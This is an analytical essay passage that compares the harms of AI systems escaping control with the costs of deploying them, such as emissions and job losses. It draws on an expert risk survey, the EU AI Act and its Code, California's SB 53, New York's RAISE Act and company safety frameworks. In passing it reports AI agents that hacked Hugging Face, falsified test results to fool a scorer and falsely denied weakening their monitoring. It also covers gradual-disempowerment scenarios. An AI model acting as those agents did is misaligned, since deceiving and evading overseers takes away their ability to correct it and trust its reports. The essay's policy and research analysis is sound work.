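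The survey covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

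| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | At least partly reversible |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term effects, up to severe damage to ecosystems |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse or irreversible loss of habitat |
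| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

The scale treats permanence inconsistently, counting it towards the severity of environmental damage but not of financial damage. A harm can also be permanent without being catastrophic, since the full version gives the extinction of a species as an example of severe damage.

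The table below gives the average probability that experts assigned to a catastrophe from each of three risks.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | about 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | between 11% and about 19% | 11% |

The business-as-usual figures are less certain than the others. For misalignment, Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the probability by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a starting point of about 17%. The environmental figure comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. Its figures need some caution because it names fraud as the panel's most common top concern, whereas Saeri and colleagues name weapons and cyberattacks. For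 inequality and unemployment, Saeri and colleagues plot the starting value in a chart but don't give the number. It probably lies between 11% and 19%, since mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk and the largest falls in the probability of catastrophe were 8 to 10 points.

The study shows the confidence intervals for these three risks only on a plot, but it gives figures for the five risks with the highest average severity. For dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts rated, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. For power centralisation, which 80 experts rated, the average was 18%, with an interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Smaller panels give wider intervals, so if the 34 environmental experts disagreed among themselves about as much as the experts on those five risks did, their interval would be roughly 13 to 20 points wide. The difference between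 9% and 12% is much too small to show which risk the experts as a whole considered more likely to end in catastrophe.

Each panel also had different members, because experts rated only risks in fields they said they knew. Someone who studies misalignment or the environmental effects of AI may take that risk more seriously than other experts do.

The ratings are still evidence against the idea that deployment costs are easier to fix. If environmental harm and misalignment both started at about 17%, mitigations lowered the first by 5 points and the second by 8. Saeri and colleagues warn that some risks may have fallen further only because they started higher, but that would not explain a difference between risks that started at the same level. A better explanation might be that a few developers can change how they train and test models, while cutting emissions or inequality requires changes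 across the economy. The two panels may also have imagined different policies, since the survey deliberately left "pragmatic" vague.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

An event counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in any one of the ten columns. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths therefore counted as catastrophic, and so did human extinction.

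One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their losses would reach the threshold exactly. Saeri and colleagues quote the expert's view that this could happen even in "benign or flourishing paths for the future". Even if the engineers all found good jobs the next year and consumers gained more than the engineers had lost, the lost salaries alone would still count as a catastrophe.

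The scale also sets $100 billion in losses beside a million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. US government agencies typically use a value of more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, which the scale would class as severe rather than catastrophic. A harm can therefore qualify as catastrophic more easily through financial losses than through deaths, which probably raises the ratings of economic harms most.

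Ordinary growth in emissions might qualify too. At today's average carbon intensity, the 1,720 TWh that AI-focused data centres could use from 2026 to 2030 would produce about 620 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne causes about $190 of damage, for a total of about $118 billion. At $51 a tonne, a figure the US government adopted in 2021, the total would be about $32 billion, which falls in the scale's gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Much of the damage would occur after 2030, so an expert who read the question strictly would have left that damage out.

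Misalignment can also reach the threshold in different ways. One expert imagined an AI system that ran laboratory experiments and created a virus that escaped and killed humanity. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause smaller economic and social damage. Human extinction would be far worse than a loss of $100 billion, but the scale puts both in its top level. A 12% chance of environmental catastrophe and a 9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment therefore do not show which risk has the greater expected harm.

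### Beliefs and frequencies

The study's percentages are averages of experts' estimates. Measuring a frequency would require a record of how many comparable five-year periods ended in catastrophe, and no such record exists for advanced AI. An average also hides disagreement. If nine experts in ten thought catastrophe impossible and the tenth put its chance at 90%, the average would be 9%, the same as if everyone had answered 9%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the chances of the worst outcomes, and that misalignment was one of the more disputed risks.

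The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes a higher probability than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01% and 0.35%. These estimates are only loosely comparable with the Delphi study's, because the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths in one of the tournaments and one million in the Delphi study.

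Combining the figures as if they were independent odds would also be a mistake. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. A single collapse could count under several headings.

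The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026. One expert thought that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. METR's 27-hour result in November 2026 was already about two-thirds of the lower figure, though on an easier standard. A panel that knew about this result and the attack on Hugging Face might rate misalignment differently.

### Which criteria separate the two

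Loss of control and deployment costs both have present and future forms, so timing does not separate them. The future forms are often just more extreme versions that have not happened yet. Permanence does not separate them either, since people have recovered from every documented departure from control so far, while some of the carbon dioxide from today's data centres will still be in the atmosphere after the companies that run them are gone.

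Loss of control and the costs of deployment differ in severity only at the most extreme outcomes. Losing control of a very capable system could conceivably kill everyone suddenly, whereas a data centre's electricity use or a call centre's closure could not. This is a good reason to give strict loss of control special attention, even at a low probability. That reason hardly applies to the recorded deviations, most of which did less damage, by any reasonable measure, than the AI industry's annual emissions.

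The two kinds of harm differ more reliably in why they are hard to stop. A misaligned system might resist being switched off, whereas a data centre keeps running because its operator, its customers and perhaps the local government want it to.

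## Where reports, laws and company policies draw the line

Most of the recent official reports, laws and company safety policies on AI cover loss of control in some form. Fewer cover lost jobs, and emissions usually come up in a separate clause or another document. When choosing which harms to cover, drafters usually consider whether a harm is specific to the most capable models, whether a developer could test for it before release, and whether another body already deals with it, as well as its cause and severity.

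### The frontier test

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave both kinds of harm about the same space, with ten pages on loss of control and eleven on the environment. Its writing group included Emma Strubell, who led the study behind the 284-tonne estimate that Bender and colleagues used. Shortly before publication, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models partly because it used more computing power on each problem. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, added a note saying that these results mattered for labour markets, loss of control and energy use, among other risks.

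The second edition, published in February 2026, kept its chapters on labour markets and loss of control but dropped the one on the environment. According to a footnote, it also dropped bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that after extensive consultation they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They focused on the areas where scientific understanding is thinnest, partly because they think the dilemma is worst there and partly to avoid duplicating other assessments. The declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had associated frontier AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and had separately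 recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. Bengio and colleagues hope to complement assessments of those broader effects, and they name one, the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

The frontier test does not clearly exclude the environment. More capable systems can do more people's jobs, which is a reason to keep the labour chapter, but they also tend to use more electricity. A long prompt to a reasoning model can use about 80 times as much as a short query to an older chatbot. Forecasts of AI's electricity demand in 2030 depend heavily on how widely people adopt agents, so the evidence on demand is thin as well. The 2026 edition mentions energy, but as a bottleneck that might slow AI progress.

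Avoiding duplication is a better reason. Energy agencies already measure data centres' electricity use and forecast its growth, and they have done similar work on other industries for decades. No comparable institution existed for loss of control. But this reason holds only if someone else brings together the evidence on environmental harm.

### What the United Nations has published

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put loss of control and environmental harm in the same chapter, under "Security, systems and environmental implications". The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa.

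One chapter covers both subjects but contains little analysis of them together. Its opening summary mentions loss of control but not the environment, which is the subject of one of six key points. That point covers energy, water, greenhouse gases, minerals, electronic waste and the risk that rebound effects may offset efficiency gains, but it gives no quantities. The panel later lists the environment and effects on the labour market among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. For the environment, this is because there is no standard way to measure and report impacts over the whole life of an AI system.

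The panel also planned a series of short briefs on pressing issues, listing "AI and the environment" as its first example. Its first brief, released in September, covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for that brief, uses "loss of control" for any case in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This is looser than the definition in Bengio and colleagues' report, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's agents probably met the looser definition for several days in July but never met the stricter one. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about that risk as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

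The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which was supposed to cover the broader concerns, therefore began with the one that the International AI Safety Report already covered in depth. This was largely because the briefs are meant for fast-moving issues and the attack had just happened. The Panel's next annual report, due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the division of labour.

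Other parts of the UN have said more about the environment. UN University's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release for a longer study, projects that the data centres powering AI will use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030 and occupy more than 14,500 square kilometres, about twice the area of greater Jakarta. The press release overstates AI's share of electricity use, because its figure is almost the same as the IEA's projection for all data centres, including those that handle email and video. *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on AI companies to disclose their carbon pollution and their use of water and land, and to commit to running entirely on renewable electricity by 2030. The disclosures would supply some of the measurements that the scientific panel found missing.

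### Assessing impacts and assessing control

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists assessing "downstream impacts" and assessing loss of control as separate fields of work.

Downstream assessment uses field tests, records of how people use AI, and forecasts to study AI's effects on people, in areas such as labour, inequality, market concentration, privacy and mental health. For example, researchers who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Casper and Mindermann think researchers greatly under-emphasise this kind of work. They also count studies of how much a model would help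 someone plan a biological attack as downstream assessment, so the field covers more than deployment costs.

Loss-of-control assessments mainly cover what a system could do and would tend to do, such as copying itself or evading oversight. Casper and Mindermann describe this work as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but they also count gradual disempowerment as a loss of control. Counting the jobs AI has replaced would therefore be research on social costs, while studying whether those workers lose political influence would be research on loss of control, though the same researchers might need to do both.

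Neither field includes energy or emissions. The guide for policymakers at the front of the document covers seven policy areas, none about jobs or the environment. The one called "AI agents in the economy" is about making agents reliable enough for businesses to adopt. The group limited itself to technical research, which may explain why it left out labour policy but does not explain why it left out energy, since measuring the electricity an AI system uses per task is a technical problem.

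### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report defines systemic risks as those that come from the widespread deployment of AI, so it counts lost jobs as a systemic risk but classes loss of control as a malfunction. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term differently, as the report points out in a footnote. Under the Act, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and could spread widely. Loss of control is a leading example of such a risk, but it is doubtful that lost jobs qualify.

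A reader who missed that footnote could badly misunderstand a rule such as "Developers must assess systemic risks." Under the report's definition, developers would have to assess risks to labour markets but not loss of control. Under the EU's definition, they would have to assess loss of control and might be able to ignore labour markets.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code.

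The Code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's further examples include risks to the environment and economic security. Job losses would have to fall under economic security or society as a whole.

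Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil-society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final version kept discrimination off the main list but required developers to work through the wider types of risk.

That step still leaves the developer much discretion. After listing possible risks, a signatory decides which are systemic. Among other conditions, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A gas-fired data centre emits carbon dioxide whether its servers run the newest model or stream films, so a developer could list environmental harm and then reasonably set it aside. A regulator might answer that only the most capable models need so many servers. The Code does not settle that argument,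 but a developer cannot set loss of control aside.

The AI Act deals with energy separately. Developers of general-purpose models must record each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation, and they may estimate it from the computing power used if they have no measurement. This duty also covers models too small to pose a systemic risk, unless they are open source. The Code's standard form has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours.

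The duty has limited force. It does not cap energy use. Developers must give the figure to regulators on request but do not have to publish it, so a town deciding whether to accept a data centre could not look it up. The form is also in the Code's chapter on transparency, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI must still meet the Act's requirement, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way.

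Environmental damage appears once more in the Act, in the definition of a "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to serious harm to the environment. A spill would qualify if software at a chemical plant opened the wrong valve and poisoned a river, but the yearly emissions of a data centre that runs normally would not. This provision follows the obedience test fairly closely, because the size of the harm matters only after something has gone wrong.

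In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to simplify the AI Act. The changes would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the definition of systemic risk or the duty to record energy use.

### A single incident

American lawmakers have relied more on numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with similar aims. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems.

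| Text | Size of harm | Wording closest to loss of control | Lost jobs | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Significant effect on the EU market | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Only under a general heading | An example of a further risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Absent | Absent |
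| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages | A model acts autonomously "other than at the request of a user" | Absent | Absent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as introduced | No figure | A system behaves contrary to its instructions, among other grounds | Erosion of "healthy labor markets" | Absent |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm would reach the threshold in "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

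Deployment costs fail both tests, however large they are. At $190 of damage per tonne, emissions from AI-focused data centres from 2026 to 2030 could cause about $118 billion in damage, more than a hundred times California's threshold. But no single incident produces that damage, and running servers on gas-fired power is not among the specified acts. Lost wages also fail because they are not damage to property.

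The single-incident rule also excludes some losses of control. Suppose 20,000 agents at different companies each ignored an instruction and destroyed $100,000 worth of data, for a total of $2 billion. A court might treat the failures as a single incident if a faulty update caused them all in one weekend, but probably not if they were spread over a year with no common trigger. SB 53 therefore covers what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks and largely leaves out accumulative ones, whether or not the agents obey their instructions.

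The law sets a lower threshold for what developers must report. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model if this injures even one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Whether these two provisions cover the attack on Hugging Face depends on their exact wording. Nobody has reported an injury, so the first would not apply. The exception for tests of deception might not apply, because the test was designed to bring out hacking. Investigators did find falsified results meant to fool an automatic scorer, but it is unclear whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. The agent that falsely denied having weakened OpenAI's monitoring is a more straightforward case,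 though a regulator would still have to show that its behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's Act, as passed in June 2025, defined safety incidents more broadly. They included any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This is close to what this field calls a departure from instructions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments, enacted in 2026, largely replaced New York's definitions with California's, including the single-incident threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

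From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The required review does not list the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department can suggest covering more companies but has no specific instruction to reconsider which harms count.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the broadest definition of loss of control. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules or works outside its intended scope, and it sets no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the definition would cover an agent that makes a booking for Tuesday when its user said Thursday. A regulator who received reports of every such error would struggle to find the serious ones.

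Yet this bill is the only one of the American texts that puts jobs and control under the same heading. Its term "adverse AI incident" covers both a loss of control and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The word "incident" fits this kind of erosion poorly, because if a country's call-centre jobs disappeared a few at a time over several years, no one could say on which day the losses became an incident.

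Some lawmakers have dealt with deployment costs in other statutes. Under EU energy law, operators of all but the smallest data centres must report their energy and water use to a European database. That law applies to the company that runs the building, which is often not the company that trained the model. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 but less than two weeks later vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report how much water they use.

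### What companies test for

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these frameworks, companies describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Companies that publish emissions figures usually do so in a separate environmental report, written by different staff for different readers.

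The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains its choice of risks more openly than most. To be fully tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risks that met these criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

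Emissions meet several of these criteria. They are certain to occur, they can be measured, and nobody knows how to remove most of the carbon dioxide from the air cheaply. The main criterion they fail is being "net new", because power stations emitted carbon dioxide long before AI. Mass unemployment might be severe enough, but it probably wouldn't be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Harms that a new ability makes possible therefore meet the criteria more easily than familiar harms that AI makes larger, even when the familiar harm is better documented.

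Loss of control had no tracked category of its own either. The 2025 framework put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a second group of risks, which the company would research but did not yet consider ready for full tracking. A year later, the company's agents worked together for days and broke into another company.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The EU Code, published two months earlier, uses almost the same words. Casper and Mindermann observe that some companies have revised their frameworks when regulations took effect or when models crossed earlier risk thresholds. If so, the risks a legislature names may also influence what companies test for in countries where its law does not apply.

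NAVER, a South Korean internet company, defines loss of control in its framework as the severe disempowerment of the human species, which it says goes far beyond the implications of current AI-enabled automation. Under this definition, replacing a company's call-centre staff with a chatbot would not count as loss of control.

NAVER's distinction works for one company's chatbot but is harder to apply to an entire economy, because severe disempowerment could be the last stage of a process that starts with ordinary automation. Casper and Mindermann include that process under loss of control, as does Chin. NAVER does not say at what point automation would become disempowerment. Its tests of individual models would be unlikely to reveal that point, because every model could pass them while people's share of economic decisions kept shrinking.

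### Is safety a property of the model?

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a broader criticism of testing models individually. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report within a week of its publication, Dobbe objected that the report's glossary defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". That definition makes safety something engineers can look for inside a model. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to the whole arrangement of software, users, managers and rules in which a model operates.

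Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that engineers developed for aircraft and other dangerous technology, and especially on the work of Nancy Leveson. The discipline's central lesson is that reliability and safety are different. A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake can still be unsafe, because a government can use it to persecute a minority. Safety also does not always require reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

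Dobbe also objected to the report's discussion of "unintended harm" from malfunctions, because it considered only the intentions of users. Once developers know that a model fabricates information, they can foresee the harm even if a user cannot. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a related complaint about the UN panel's preliminary report. The panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, which leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio points out that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

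The events of July 2026 support Dobbe's central point. A test of the model alone could have shown that OpenAI's agents were willing to cheat, but not that staff would decide to let a suspicious run continue or that the company would restart the tests without understanding the messages its agents had left. The UN panel similarly concluded that people need assurance about both the AI and the system around it.

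Dobbe also connects technical ideas of safety with the neglect of what the brief calls planetary crises, including climate change and deepening inequality. This step is less well supported, because looking at the whole system adds causes to the analysis, such as tired staff or commercial pressure, but does not by itself add harms. Investigators could study every manager and rule at OpenAI to learn why its agents attacked Hugging Face and have no reason to mention carbon emissions. Including emissions requires a separate decision that safety should also cover harm from normal operation.

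The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report added a chapter on building societal resilience, which covers institutions and infrastructure outside the model, and dropped the chapter on the environment. It therefore considers more of the system around a model than the first edition did, but fewer of the harms. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers.

A narrow scope does make duties easier to enforce. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan. An inspector can check whether a company ran the hacking tests it had promised. A duty to prevent harm to "society as a whole" would give the inspector much less to check, and no company can test before release whether someone in Manila will lose a job to its model three years later. A developer responsible for every kind of harm may also find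 it easy to argue that someone else caused each particular one.

This argument supports specific duties, but it is weaker as a reason to cover loss of control and leave out deployment costs, because some of those costs are easier to check. Electricity use is easier to measure than whether a model would resist being switched off, especially now that some models can tell when they are being tested. The EU's requirement to record energy use is narrow and fairly easy to enforce, and lawmakers could make it more useful by requiring developers to publish the figure. Rules about people and organisations can also be specific. Aviation authorities certify engines and limit pilots' flying hours, and an AI regulator could require a named person to approve the restart of any test that had set off an alarm.

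## Causes and remedies that the two share

To save time, a company racing its rivals may shorten the tests of a new model and run it on gas turbines rather than wait years for a grid connection. Shorter tests make the model more likely to depart from its instructions, and the turbines add to emissions. Competition is one of four proposed links between loss of control and the social and ecological harms of deployment. The others are that people lose influence as AI takes over their work, that they come to depend too heavily on AI systems to switch them off, and that a system outside human control damages the environment.

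### Competition between developers

Every developer might prefer that all of them test for three months, but a developer that does so alone may lose customers. Schön and colleagues describe the same problem for the environment. A company that delays a product to assess its environmental harm risks its place in the market, while a company that leaves others to bear the harm has lower costs, which pressures its competitors to do the same. Similarly, Stix and colleagues argue that even operators who start out careful will give AI systems wider access as the expected profit grows.

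Competition also speeds up automation, because a firm whose rivals have cut their wage bills may have to do the same. An expert on waste-sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that some customers simply compare the cost of the machine with the cost of human labour, and go ahead if the machine will pay for itself in less than about two years.

There is little direct evidence that competition shortens testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, was giving testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, so the shorter time does not prove the tests got worse. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6%, which made it one of the five most severe risks. They put the chance at 10% or less with pragmatic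 mitigations. They seem to think fairly ordinary policies could ease the pressure, though these figures are opinions too.

It is less clear that reducing competition would reduce both harms. A company with no rivals would have more time to test its models, but it would still save money by buying cheap gas-fired power and replacing staff. Competition can even reduce energy use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek matched the performance of similar models with a fraction of the computing, which Schön and colleagues take as evidence that the industry's "bigger is better" approach was a choice. Competition explains the speed of construction and automation better than it explains why they happen.

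### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary automation could end in a loss of control without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to do it. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

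Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays for their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could eventually do almost any mental task better and more cheaply than people, so there might be no other work to move to. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that workers were safe from a later collapse.

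Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by income tax has a reason to run good schools, and one that orders its army to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will refuse. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out.

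The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to die out with that community, which has limited how destructive beliefs can become. If AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most of what people read and watch, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one only shifts the burden to the healthy one. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the tax.

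In this scenario, people might stay rich while their share of economic and political decisions shrank towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen while every AI system did what its owner asked. By the obedience test, each worker's dismissal along the way would be a deployment cost, yet people could end up with no clear way to regain control.

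### Objections to the argument

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the people who own capital. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI advisers gave them truthful advice, since such a small group should be able to coordinate. On this view, automation would probably concentrate power among a few people unless the AI systems were misaligned. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

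Whether power goes to machines or to fifty owners matters for the argument, because a world run by fifty people is still under human control, though the difference might matter little to a former call-centre worker. But ownership protects the owners only while a state enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments cannot go back to earning a wage if they lose them. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The British monarchy is another precedent, since officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he does not decide how to spend them. However, that handover was not quiet, because monarchs gave up much of their power after rebellions and a civil war.

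Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, whose own decisions are often selfish or incompetent, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people who expected to lose their livelihoods might respond by forming movements, demanding bans or fighting one another, perhaps long before AI could replace them. Jedlička expects this to make the future less predictable, though not necessarily safer.

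Resistance has often worked because the powerful needed the people who resisted. A strike, for example, hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, but it would lose that effect once AI could replace everyone. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people act while they still have leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more optimistic and expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could then direct support to people who lost their jobs.

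The weakest step in the argument is from lost economic leverage to lost political power, and oil states provide only limited evidence for it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend generously on citizens who have little say in how they are ruled. This looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, perhaps because it was one long before it found oil. But every existing state still needs its citizens to work, so none of these countries shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

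*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control over AI as an existential catastrophe only if people lose meaningful influence over AI and have no realistic means of getting it back. A country could hand most of its administration to AI and meet neither condition if its parliament could still change the arrangement.

### Dependence and the cost of switching off

Suppose a city's water company lets an AI system run its pumps, and the system develops a fault that causes $100,000 of damage a day. If the former operators still work there, running the pumps by hand costs an extra $40,000 a day, so the company switches the system off. If the same fault develops five years later, after the operators have left, switching off would cost $300,000 a day, so the company keeps the faulty system running even though the off switch still works.

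Skills may disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Connections between systems can make the harm worse. Schön and colleagues note that companies are building AI into power grids, water distribution and transport, where a local failure can spread. Many of these companies rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect several unrelated industries at once.

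Dependence also makes emissions harder to cut. A gas-fired power station can run for decades, and its owners and lenders will want it to. An expert on the oil and gas industry told Schön and colleagues that some data centres were seeking direct gas connections, which would make them major buyers of fossil fuels. A government that wanted to close a power station that supplied a data centre would face objections from the data centre's customers as well as the gas company.

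Officials could become dependent on AI while keeping their formal powers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign decisions while AI infrastructure determines which options are realistic. *The Many Paths to Permanent Disempowerment* covers a related scenario in which people can veto what AI systems do, but those who stop to use the veto fall behind those who do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage in which workers compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the most efficient teams were those whose human members let the assistant's values replace their own, important work could drift away from what people want, even with a person still nominally in charge.

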